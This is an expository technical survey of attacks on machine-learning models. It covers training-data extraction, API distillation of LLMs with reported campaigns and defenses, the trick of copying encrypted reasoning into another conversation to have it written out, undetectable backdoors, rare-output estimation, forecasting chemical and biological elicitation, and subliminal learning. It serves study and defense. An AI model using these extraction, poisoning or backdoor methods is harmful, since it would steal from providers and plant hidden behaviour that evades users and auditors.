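| 99% | 60.5% | 1 | 4 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 9 | 38 |
| 90% | 0.52% | 135 | 580 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | about 48,600 | about 210,000 |

Small differences in the probability of each token therefore greatly change the number of attempts needed to extract a passage. The passage in the third row is (580, 95%)-discoverable, but a test of 100 attempts would miss it about 60% of the time.

A simpler test has the model always choose the most likely token and checks whether the passage comes out. This can miss text that is easy to extract by repeated sampling. Suppose 49 of the passage's 50 tokens each have a 99% probability, but the remaining one has 40% and a different token has 60%. The simpler test always picks the wrong token at that point, so it never produces the passage. With random sampling, the chance q of producing the whole passage in one attempt is about 24%, and 11 attempts give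 a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

An auditor who has the training text and can see the model's token probabilities can calculate q directly, without sampling thousands of answers. An attacker who lacks the text can't do this and may not recognise a memorised passage when it appears, so an outsider could confidently identify fewer passages than are discoverable.

### Extracting questions from a fine-tuned model

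Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, measured extraction by an attacker who doesn't know how any of the hidden passages begin. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised collection. Their collections contained 5,040 ordinary training records of questions and answers about mathematics or programming. The attacker tried to recover the questions from the model's text output alone.

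The attacker had a list of about 400 topics and repeatedly asked the model for a question about each. The budget allowed an average of 100 attempts per topic, or roughly 40,000 in total. After each round, the attacker dropped the topics that seemed least promising, so the rest received more attempts.

Furukawa and Oprea counted a training question as recovered if at least one output matched it almost word for word. The attacker recovered 2.38% of the questions from Qwen2.5-14B and 1.90% from Llama-3.1-8B, which had been trained on a different collection. For Qwen2.5-14B, that is about 120 questions, with more than 300 attempts for each one recovered. Some matches may not reflect memorisation, since mathematics questions often use similar wording.

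The attacker recovered much more after adding 50 examples of their own to the training data. The examples linked topics to questions, which made the model more likely to reproduce other contributors' questions when asked about a topic. The share recovered rose to 8.84% for Qwen2.5-14B and 5.85% for Llama-3.1-8B, not counting the attacker's own questions. For Qwen2.5-14B, that reduced the number of attempts needed to about 90 per recovered question.

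## Cloning large language models through their interfaces

An attacker who copies a large language model usually wants its abilities, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, more than any text it has memorised. The standard method is distillation, which means training a clone on the target's written answers. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but distillation becomes extraction when the target's owner hasn't agreed to it.

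### Training a clone on text answers

A language model writes one token at a time. For a prompt x that the target answered with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the attacker adjusts the clone's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ ln P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)).

P is the probability the clone assigns to the target's next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the target's answer contains the token "Lima" and the clone gave it a probability of 25%, that token adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds 0.69. A 500-token answer contains 500 such corrections, so one probe can teach a clone much more than one label from an image classifier.

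Even so, no budget covers more than a tiny part of the possible prompts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 prompts of 20 tokens, most of them gibberish but many sensible. Apart from a few popular questions, users will send prompts the attacker never tried. Traffic coverage in the accuracy formula is therefore close to zero, and the clone's score depends almost entirely on its accuracy on unprobed inputs.

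How well a clone matches its target on prompts the attacker never sent depends mainly on pretraining, the training on a large collection of text that comes before any fine-tuning. Attackers usually start with an open model that can already write grammatically, translate, do arithmetic and recall common facts. The target's answers mostly influence which of these abilities the clone uses and how it presents the results. For example, training on a few hundred English answers that show their working step by step may lead the clone to do the same in Spanish. But the clone still has to guess isolated facts that appear in neither the answers nor its pretraining text.

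Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 15 trillion tokens. Ten thousand answers of 1,500 tokens each would add 15 million tokens, about a millionth as many.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this method's limits. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using 300,000 to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the clones' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

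On standard benchmarks, however, the clones closed little or none of the gap between the starting model and ChatGPT for tasks that the imitation data didn't heavily cover. Adding more general conversations didn't help. The clones had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but their answers were less accurate, which a rater can easily miss without checking each fact.

Starting with a larger model improved the clone more than adding imitation data did. Training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions that people typed into Google, also brought the clone considerably closer to ChatGPT on that benchmark.

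For a language model, it makes more sense to measure coverage by kind of task than by individual prompt, because a few thousand probes on one kind of task can improve the clone's answers to other questions of that kind but may do nothing for a different skill. The starting models of 2023 were also weak by later standards, so clones built on them had much more to learn from the probes.

### Learning from written-out reasoning

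Later target models generated pages of reasoning before answering, and attackers who could collect this text got much more from each probe. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning for 59,000 questions from a version of Google's Gemini that displayed it. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different subsets of this data and tested the resulting models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

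| Examples used for fine-tuning | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 15 |
| All 59,000 | 16 |

The selected thousand did almost as well as the full collection. With only 30 problems, the exact scores are uncertain, but a confident style couldn't have raised them because the answers are whole numbers.

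DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a larger gain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning from its own much larger model. The fine-tuned model solved an average of 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers but provides no worked examples, solved 47.0%. DeepSeek owned the larger model and faced no query limit, so the experiment shows how much such data can improve a model, but not how much of it an outsider could collect.

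These results changed one conclusion from 2023, because the clones gained real problem-solving ability. Nie and colleagues' small model, which recovered 96% of its target's advantage in school mathematics from written-out solutions, also supports this. But the researchers trained all three clones largely on mathematics and tested them on mathematics, so the results don't contradict the finding that gains are limited to tasks similar to the imitation data.

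### Six attacks with up to 10,000 probes

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks under the same conditions. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every clone started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same developer.

The simplest attack, SeqKD, fine-tunes the clone on the target's answers. SODA starts with SeqKD's clone and trains it to prefer the target's answers to its own. LoRD and GAD also use the clone's own answers during training, and GAD adds a second program that learns to tell the two models apart. All four draw their probes from a pool of 100,000 prompts: 80% are real user messages to chatbots, and 20% are from public collections of questions. Model Leeching puts pool questions into fixed templates and keeps only the answer it can pick out of each reply. QEDKS begins with three questions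 and generates the rest from templates and follow-up questions.

The researchers measured accuracy on six standard benchmarks, after removing from the pool any prompt that exactly matched a test question. They measured fidelity on 3,000 other prompts from the pool. Two language models rarely write identical answers, so the researchers used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts. On their scale, identical answers score 1, and answers no more alike than unrelated sentences score near 0.

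All six attacks got 1,000 probes, and four of them also ran with 100 and 10,000.

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 probes | Accuracy, 1,000 | Accuracy, 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 probes | Fidelity, 1,000 | Fidelity, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
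| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Using a hundred times as many probes raised accuracy by only half a point with SODA and lowered it with the other three attacks. Some of these differences may be noise, since a SeqKD clone with 1,000 probes and the same pair of models scored 58.3% instead of 61.1% in another part of the study.

The scores after 100 probes probably reflect the starting model more than the attack. With SeqKD's settings, 100 examples allow only three or four updates to the clone's weights, assuming training ran on one processor. Meta had also trained the starting model to behave as an assistant, so its answers probably already resembled the target's. Liu and colleagues give no score for this model before extraction, so it isn't clear whether the probes improved it.

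The results on school mathematics also suggest that the clone had most of its ability before it was trained on the probes. About 2% of the pool came from GSM8K, a collection of such problems, so roughly 20 of the 1,000 probes did. The SeqKD clone solved 85% of the 1,319 test problems. It could hardly have learned that much arithmetic from 20 examples, or even from 60, counting those from another mathematics collection.

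A second pair of models gives a rough idea of how much the clone's starting point affects fidelity. The clone started as Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't had assistant training, and the target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. SeqKD's fidelity after 1,000 probes was −0.02. Assistant training may not explain all of the difference in fidelity between the two pairs, because they differ in other ways too.

### Why fidelity fell with a larger budget

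The loss of fidelity with SeqKD and SODA can't be due to poorer coverage. Their 10,000 probes include the first 1,000, which include the first 100, so the attacker keeps all the earlier answers. A clone that looked up its answers in a stored table could only have improved with more probes.

The cause must lie in the training, or in what the clone learned from the added answers. After 10,000 probes, an average of 46% of the four-token sequences in each of the SeqKD clone's answers repeated earlier ones, compared with 12% after 1,000 probes. Liu and colleagues didn't tune the clone's adapter settings separately for each budget, or check whether an earlier version of each clone did better than the final one. A real attacker could do both. An attacker with 10,000 answers can also discard 9,900 of them, so a larger budget never makes the best achievable clone worse.

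Model Leeching lost fidelity for a different reason. Its clone was trained on extracted answers instead of complete replies, so it stopped writing like the target. After 1,000 probes, its accuracy was still nearly the highest of the six, whereas the 2023 clones that sounded like ChatGPT had much less of its knowledge.

Average accuracy also hides large differences between tasks. With 1,000 probes, GAD solved 86% of the GSM8K problems, the best score of the six attacks, but answered only 35% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Model Leeching scored 77% on GSM8K and 63% on MMLU. An attacker who wants a mathematics tutor would therefore choose a different method from one who wants a general reference tool, even with the same query budget.

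The benchmark shows that we can tell little about the clone from the number of probes alone. It doesn't show that coverage is unimportant, because the clone started with most of the skills tested. A fairer test of coverage would use tasks that the target can do and the starting model can't, and compare clones trained with and without probes on those tasks.

### The budgets that companies report

Commercial providers describe far larger query budgets than any in the benchmark. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese developers had over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is over 1,600 times the benchmark's maximum budget.

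| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Skills that Anthropic says it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and coordinating software tools |

The content of the probes may matter more than these totals. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer, which produces the kind of text that worked well in *s1*. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use these grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the clone learns from its own attempts as well as from the target's answers.

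According to Anthropic, MiniMax adapted its campaign when Anthropic released a new model, redirecting nearly half of its traffic there within 24 hours. That share of its query budget then went to collecting answers from the stronger model.

Other providers have reported smaller numbers. Google counted more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in one campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, or about four per user. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it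 had fully disrupted the campaign.

Anthropic alleged that month that Moonshot had run another campaign, passing almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day. An attacker who forwards real requests gets probes from the same distribution that the clone will face in use, and they look natural because ordinary people wrote them.

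### Replies, and what the counts leave out

The companies making these accusations sell competing products, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but Johnson points out that OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence for this. Anthropic gave somewhat more detail in February, including links between internet addresses, payment methods shared across accounts, and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

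In July, before OpenAI's post appeared, Moonshot denied that distillation produced its Kimi K3 model, according to Tom's Hardware. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to similar allegations from the US government, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic also calls distillation widely used and legitimate, so the dispute is mainly about permission and whether the accused firms did what the providers allege.

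The counts don't measure how good the clones became. An exchange might contain one line or a whole programming session, and some attempts fail. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI described the July requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful", and OpenAI gave no success rate. Anthropic asserts that these Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it published no measurements of the clones to support this.

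To measure the effect of the target's answers, someone would have to train the same starting model twice, with and without them, and compare the results. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar internal study, which compares student models trained on what users normally see with student models that also get the teacher's exact reasoning. An accuser can't run this comparison on a rival's model without the rival's starting model and training data.

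Testing the finished clone isn't a reliable way to detect extraction. Liu and colleagues tried DuFFin, which tests for extraction by counting how often a suspect model and the target choose the same answers to 508 multiple-choice questions. The three clones agreed with the target on 25% to 47% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers hadn't trained on the target's answers, agreed on 71%, so an investigator who relied on this test would have accused the wrong model. Its score may be high because it belongs to the same family as the target.

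### Price, rate limits and account checks

Providers can reduce how many useful answers an attacker gets, but not how many probes a good clone needs. Price alone does little to deter a large company. At Coşğun and colleagues' prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, an exchange with 1,000 tokens in each direction costs 1.2 cents, so 16 million exchanges would cost $192,000.

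A rate limit restricts each account, so it works only if the attacker has few accounts. At 20 requests a minute, the rate in OpenAI's example, one account would need about 556 days to send 16 million requests, while 24,000 accounts would need 33 minutes. Providers therefore put much of their effort into finding and closing linked accounts.

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, and says that laboratories there get around this by buying access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic has since tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which attackers had exploited most often. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees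 had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to the policy journal Just Security.

### Detecting extraction traffic

A provider can also look for suspicious patterns in the prompts. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors that compare batches of 50 prompts with ordinary traffic. Two, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch from QEDKS, whose templates and follow-up questions form an unusual pattern. Each of the three detectors flagged at most one batch in 20 from SeqKD, whose probes look natural.

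The false alarm rates are harder to judge because the test included only four batches of harmless traffic. MMD and SEAT flagged none of them, but a detector that wrongly flags half of all harmless batches would have about a 6% chance of doing the same. PRADA, the third detector, flagged one of the four and missed every QEDKS batch.

Real providers have more evidence of extraction than the text of 50 prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest extraction. Providers can also link accounts by the timing of their requests and shared payment methods.

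Attackers therefore have to consider detection when choosing probes. Concentrating the budget on one valuable skill improves the clone most, according to the experiments from 2023 and 2025, but produces repetitive traffic that detectors find easily. Forwarding ordinary customers' requests avoids suspicious wording but uses much of the budget on questions the clone could already answer. The customers' requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded would have looked normal individually, yet Anthropic still connected the accounts.

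When a provider suspects extraction but isn't sure, it can return altered answers that are less useful for training. eSecurity Planet reports that American security agencies recommend targeted changes of this kind. In the benchmark, a method called ADS lowered the accuracy of the clone made by the QEDKS attack from 63.3% to 59.8%, but lowered SeqKD's by less than a point and raised SODA's slightly. Trace Rewriting, which rewrites each complete answer before the provider releases it, lowered the accuracy of all three clones by less than a point.

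### Hiding the reasoning

Many providers now withhold their models' full reasoning and show only the answer, sometimes with a summary. An attacker therefore learns less from each probe but can still send as many. But a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI sends the reasoning to the customer's computer as an encrypted block, and the customer returns it with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it.

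The attackers in July exploited this arrangement by copying an encrypted block from one conversation into another and asking the model there to write out its contents. OpenAI says that nobody broke the encryption. Independent researchers had found a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When they gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, the weaker model copied it out as plain text. The same attacks stopped working after the providers acknowledged the researchers' report.

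OpenAI later tested its new protections with automated attacks designed to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. The average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. If those rates applied independently to each attempt, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per success instead of about two. The test was internal, and new kinds of attack might succeed more often.

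On 12 October, Anthropic said its own measures had cut attackers' extraction of reasoning tokens by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also accused another Chinese developer, Z.ai, of trying to distill Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, Anthropic stops older models with weaker protection from reading reasoning produced by newer ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the resulting reasoning. Anthropic uses two classifiers to look for attempts to extract it, and sometimes bans linked accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins.

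Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks. Suppose it blocks 99 attempts out of 100, and each attempt sends 1,000 tokens at the price used above. The one successful exchange costs the attacker 1.2 cents if blocked attempts are free, or 21 cents in total if each blocked attempt costs 0.2 cents. Honest customers may also have to pay for requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%, but even 0.1% of ten million legitimate requests would be 10,000 wrongly blocked.

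The claimed 90% to 99% reduction in data might weaken clones by much less than that if attackers can still choose which reasoning to extract. In *s1*, a model trained on a careful selection of less than 2% of the examples solved only one problem fewer than a model trained on the full collection. Long programming tasks may need more examples than competition mathematics, however. The figures also come from Anthropic's own platform, so they don't show whether attackers moved to other providers. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long its protections will withstand new techniques.

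## Rare triggers, rare outputs and traits that leak through unrelated answers

An attacker can send a chatbot 10,000 ordinary questions and still miss rare outputs and rare triggers. A rare output appears only occasionally in reply to an ordinary question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Repeating the question can reveal it. A rare trigger is an input that hardly anyone sends but that changes the chatbot's behaviour every time, so the attacker can find it only by sending that input.

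### When repeating a question helps

If a question produces a certain output with probability p on each attempt, the attacker needs about 3/p independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it (the rule of three). For an output that appears once in 10,000 attempts on average, that is about 30,000 attempts.

A deterministic target always gives the same answer to the same input, so p is either 0 or 1 for each input. The first attempt shows which, and repeating it 29,999 times adds no information, so the attacker has to change the input. If only one input in N works and the others reveal nothing about which one it is, finding it can take N − 1 probes, as with the door controller.

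The table compares three imaginary chatbots. Each gives a forbidden answer to one random request in 10,000 on average.

| When the forbidden answer appears | Chance of seeing it by repeating one random question 30,000 times | Chance of seeing it with 30,000 random questions |
|---|---|---|
| On 1 attempt in 10,000, whatever the question | 95% | 95% |
| On 1 attempt in 100, for 1 question in 100 | 1% | 95% |
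| On every attempt, for 1 question in 10,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

An attacker who doesn't know which kind of rarity they face should therefore keep changing the question. Once they suspect a particular question, repeating it is worthwhile. With the second chatbot, an attacker who already has a question that works needs only about 300 attempts.

The last column applies only if the attacker's random questions sometimes contain the trigger. If the trigger is a 20-character password, ordinary questions will practically never contain it.

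### Backdoors that efficient questioning can't find

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only on secret inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm could plant a backdoor and then charge applicants to learn which tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, would guarantee approval. The bank's tests on held-out applications would show nothing unusual.

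Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors of this kind are infeasible to find. Their method uses digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key can create and anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. It gives whatever answer the firm chose if the signature is valid, and its normal answer otherwise. To activate the backdoor, the firm signs the message part of an application and writes the signature into the other part.

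Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. This holds even for someone who can query both versions or read the backdoored classifier's full description. Efficient here means that running time grows at most polynomially, so the proof doesn't rule out trying every possible signature. But if each message had one valid signature among 2^256 possibilities, guessing it at random would take around 10^77 attempts.

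The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them. The result also covers only backdoors built in this way. A carelessly made backdoor, such as one that responds to a common word, may be easy to find.

The result means that an extraction attacker's clone will normally lack the backdoor. Every feasible probe gets the answer that the original classifier would have given, so the attacker builds the same clone as if the backdoor didn't exist. Ordinary fidelity tests can't reveal the difference because their inputs don't contain valid signatures. The missing backdoor may benefit the attacker, but an auditor can't treat a harmless clone as evidence that the target is harmless.

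Someone who steals the model file, by contrast, also gets the backdoor, and further training may not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves the network unchanged.

Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't necessarily help an attacker copy it. With the signature method, an attacker who intercepts some triggered applications can add those exact inputs to the clone, but can't produce new ones. In another construction, the firm activates the backdoor by adding the same secret key to any input. An attacker who obtains one input both with and without the key can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on any input. The advantage of this construction for the firm is that nobody can efficiently detect the backdoor, even from the model's weights and training data, provided that certain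 lattice problems are hard.

The signature backdoor leaves ordinary answers exactly as they were. But training a hidden behaviour into a model in the usual way changes weights that the model also uses for other inputs, so some ordinary answers may change slightly.

### Estimating a rate without recovering the behaviour

If a behaviour appears on one input in a billion, an attacker needs about three billion random probes for a 95% chance of seeing it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate such a rate with far fewer probes.

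Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were independently drawn tokens, such as random English words or pieces of Python code, and the rare event was the model choosing a particular token next. They first measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input. They then selected tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method 65,536 model calls. A random sample of that size has less than a 1% chance of containing an event with a rate of one in ten million.

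The more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose one input in a million contains a certain word, and 60% of those inputs cause the event. If a researcher put the word in half of 1,000 test inputs, about 300 would cause the event. The word would be 500,000 times more common than usual, so each event would count as 1/500,000, or 0.000002. The estimated rate would be 300 × 0.000002/1,000, or six in ten million, which is the true rate.

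The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal activations. One such method records the activations for n random inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial records, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs. The method then counts how many would produce the rare token. It assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling.

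These methods are mainly useful to a model's owner or an auditor. The two importance-sampling methods need the model's gradients, and the extrapolation methods need its activations or logits. An attacker who receives only text has none of these.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also found that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest events, so it estimates their rate as zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting the estimates to fit known true rates, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead divide a rare event into a series of more common stages. For example, an event with a rate of one in 100 million could be the last of eight stages, with a tenth of the cases at each stage reaching the next. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was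 more accurate than the earlier extrapolation method on two of three small models and about equal on the third. The extrapolation method did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to guess too high.

An attacker may know accurately how often a behaviour occurs without knowing which inputs cause it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Treating its output as random gives a good estimate of how often a particular result occurs, one time in 2^256, but finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Parulekar and Liu's method likewise searches the model's internal activations without having to find a text that would cause them. If an attacker made a clone misbehave on a random one in a billion inputs, the clone would match the target's rate but almost certainly misbehave on the wrong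 inputs.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied a mixture of rare inputs and rare outputs. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows a chosen behaviour. A few queries usually have much higher probabilities than the rest, and a larger set of queries is likely to contain some with even higher probabilities.

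Jones and colleagues' forecast assumes that the logarithm of these extreme probabilities follows a power law, which they fit to the ten highest scores in the sample. For example, suppose the threshold for the worst 1% of queries is an elicitation probability of 0.03%, and the threshold for the worst 0.1% is 1.8%. The natural logarithms are about −8 and −4, so making the group ten times smaller halves the logarithm. If this pattern continues, the threshold is 14% for the worst 0.01% and 37% for the worst 0.001%. A developer could therefore learn from 1,000 queries that one of the next 100,000 is likely to be dangerous.

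Researchers tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to predict the highest probability that any single query among 90,000 would elicit such instructions, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution were too low 72% of the time.

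Most of these experiments used the exact probability of one specified answer, which an outsider often can't see. An outsider who sees only text can measure an elicitation probability only by repeating the query. When Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, at least a million in total. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

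The forecasts don't identify the worst query. The researcher also has to specify the behaviour in advance, so the method doesn't help an attacker who wants to discover a target's hidden behaviours. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the sample. A secret trigger breaks this assumption because the sample contains no weaker versions of it to extrapolate from.

### A preference passed on through number sequences

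In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a clone can acquire a preference from a target's answers even though the answers don't mention it. They called this subliminal learning. It seems to contradict the pattern so far, that an attacker has little chance of copying behaviour that none of the probes reveal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

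1. The researchers give the target a hidden instruction saying, for example, that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, leaving 10,000 examples.
4. They fine-tune a clone on these examples without the hidden instruction. The clone starts as the same model as the target.
5. They ask the clone about its favourite animal.

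Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A control clone, trained on numbers from a target without the hidden instruction, chose cats in 2.9%. The clone trained on numbers from the cat-loving target chose cats in 91.1%.

Answers to questions further from the subject of animals didn't necessarily leak less. In another test by Li and colleagues, clones trained on answers to random-number prompts chose cats 90.8% of the time, compared with 63.1% for gibberish prompts and 34.3% for medical questions.

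### A digit classifier trained without digits

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image classifier, where it is easier to study because the researchers control everything the clone is trained on. In Li and colleagues' version, the network has one output for each of the ten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Both sets use the same hidden layer.

The researchers train the target to recognise handwritten digits, using only its ten outputs for digits. Its extra outputs change too, because training alters the hidden layer. They then feed random noise to the target and the clone, and train the clone to match only the target's extra outputs. The clone never receives a picture of a digit, a label or the target's digit scores.

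| Condition | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|
| Clone started with the same weights as the target | 75.2% |
| Clone started with different weights | 9.5% |
| Clone received no training | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights, but training couldn't change the hidden layer | 8.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%, so the clone with different starting weights learned nothing useful. The last row shows that the information passed through the hidden layer. With more extra outputs, clones that started with the target's weights reached about 83%.

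Random noise worked better here than real pictures of digits, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because noise affects more of the hidden layer's features. But in Kariyappa and colleagues' attack on a photograph classifier, noise probes produced a clone that did no better than guessing. That task was harder, and the attacker also didn't know the target's starting weights.

### Why the same starting weights matter

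Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, a small training step on the target's answers moves a clone in a direction that agrees with the target's own training. The result applies to a clone that starts with the target's original weights, and it holds even if the probes are unrelated to that training.

We can see why from a simplified argument. Let d be the list of small changes that training made to the target's weights. For a given probe, let s be the list of how much the answer changes when each weight changes slightly. The product s·d is the sum we get by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.

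- Because the clone still has the original weights, its answer differs from the target's by about s·d.
- Training the clone to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by η(s·d)s, where η is a small positive number.
- Multiplying this change by d in the same way gives η(s·d)², which can't be negative.

The clone's step therefore never points away from the target's change. If d came from a training step that improved the target at some task, the clone's step also improves the clone at that task or makes no difference, as long as both steps are small.

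Suppose a target model and an attacker's clone both start with two weights, u and v, equal to 1. Each model answers number questions with u + v, and u alone determines how much it favours cats. Training raises the target's u to 1.2, so its answer to a number question rises from 2 to 2.2. The attacker then trains the clone to give the same answer. Gradient descent raises both of the clone's weights equally, to 1.1, so the clone now favours cats more, although the attacker asked only number questions.

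Now suppose the clone starts with u = 0.4 and v = 2. It answers 2.4, so training lowers both weights by 0.1 to reach 2.2. The clone now matches the target on number questions but favours cats less than before. Without the same starting point, the direction of the correction doesn't reliably show the target's preference.

Real training takes many steps, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the result of a whole training run. In Li and colleagues' digit experiment, the agreement at each step was weak and noisy, but it stayed positive and added up over time for clones with the target's starting weights. It stayed close to zero for clones with different starting weights.

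### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences did not transmit preferences between models with independent starting weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes this transfer as most consistent when the target and the clone come from the same model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many pairs of small language models with different settings and compared each clone with control clones trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how often a clone favoured the chosen animal more than every control did, and how large the increase was in those cases. Every row uses only Pythia models except the last, which pairs Pythia with OLMo, a family with a different architecture.

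| Relation between target and clone | Clones that exceeded every control | Median increase among those clones |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
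| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

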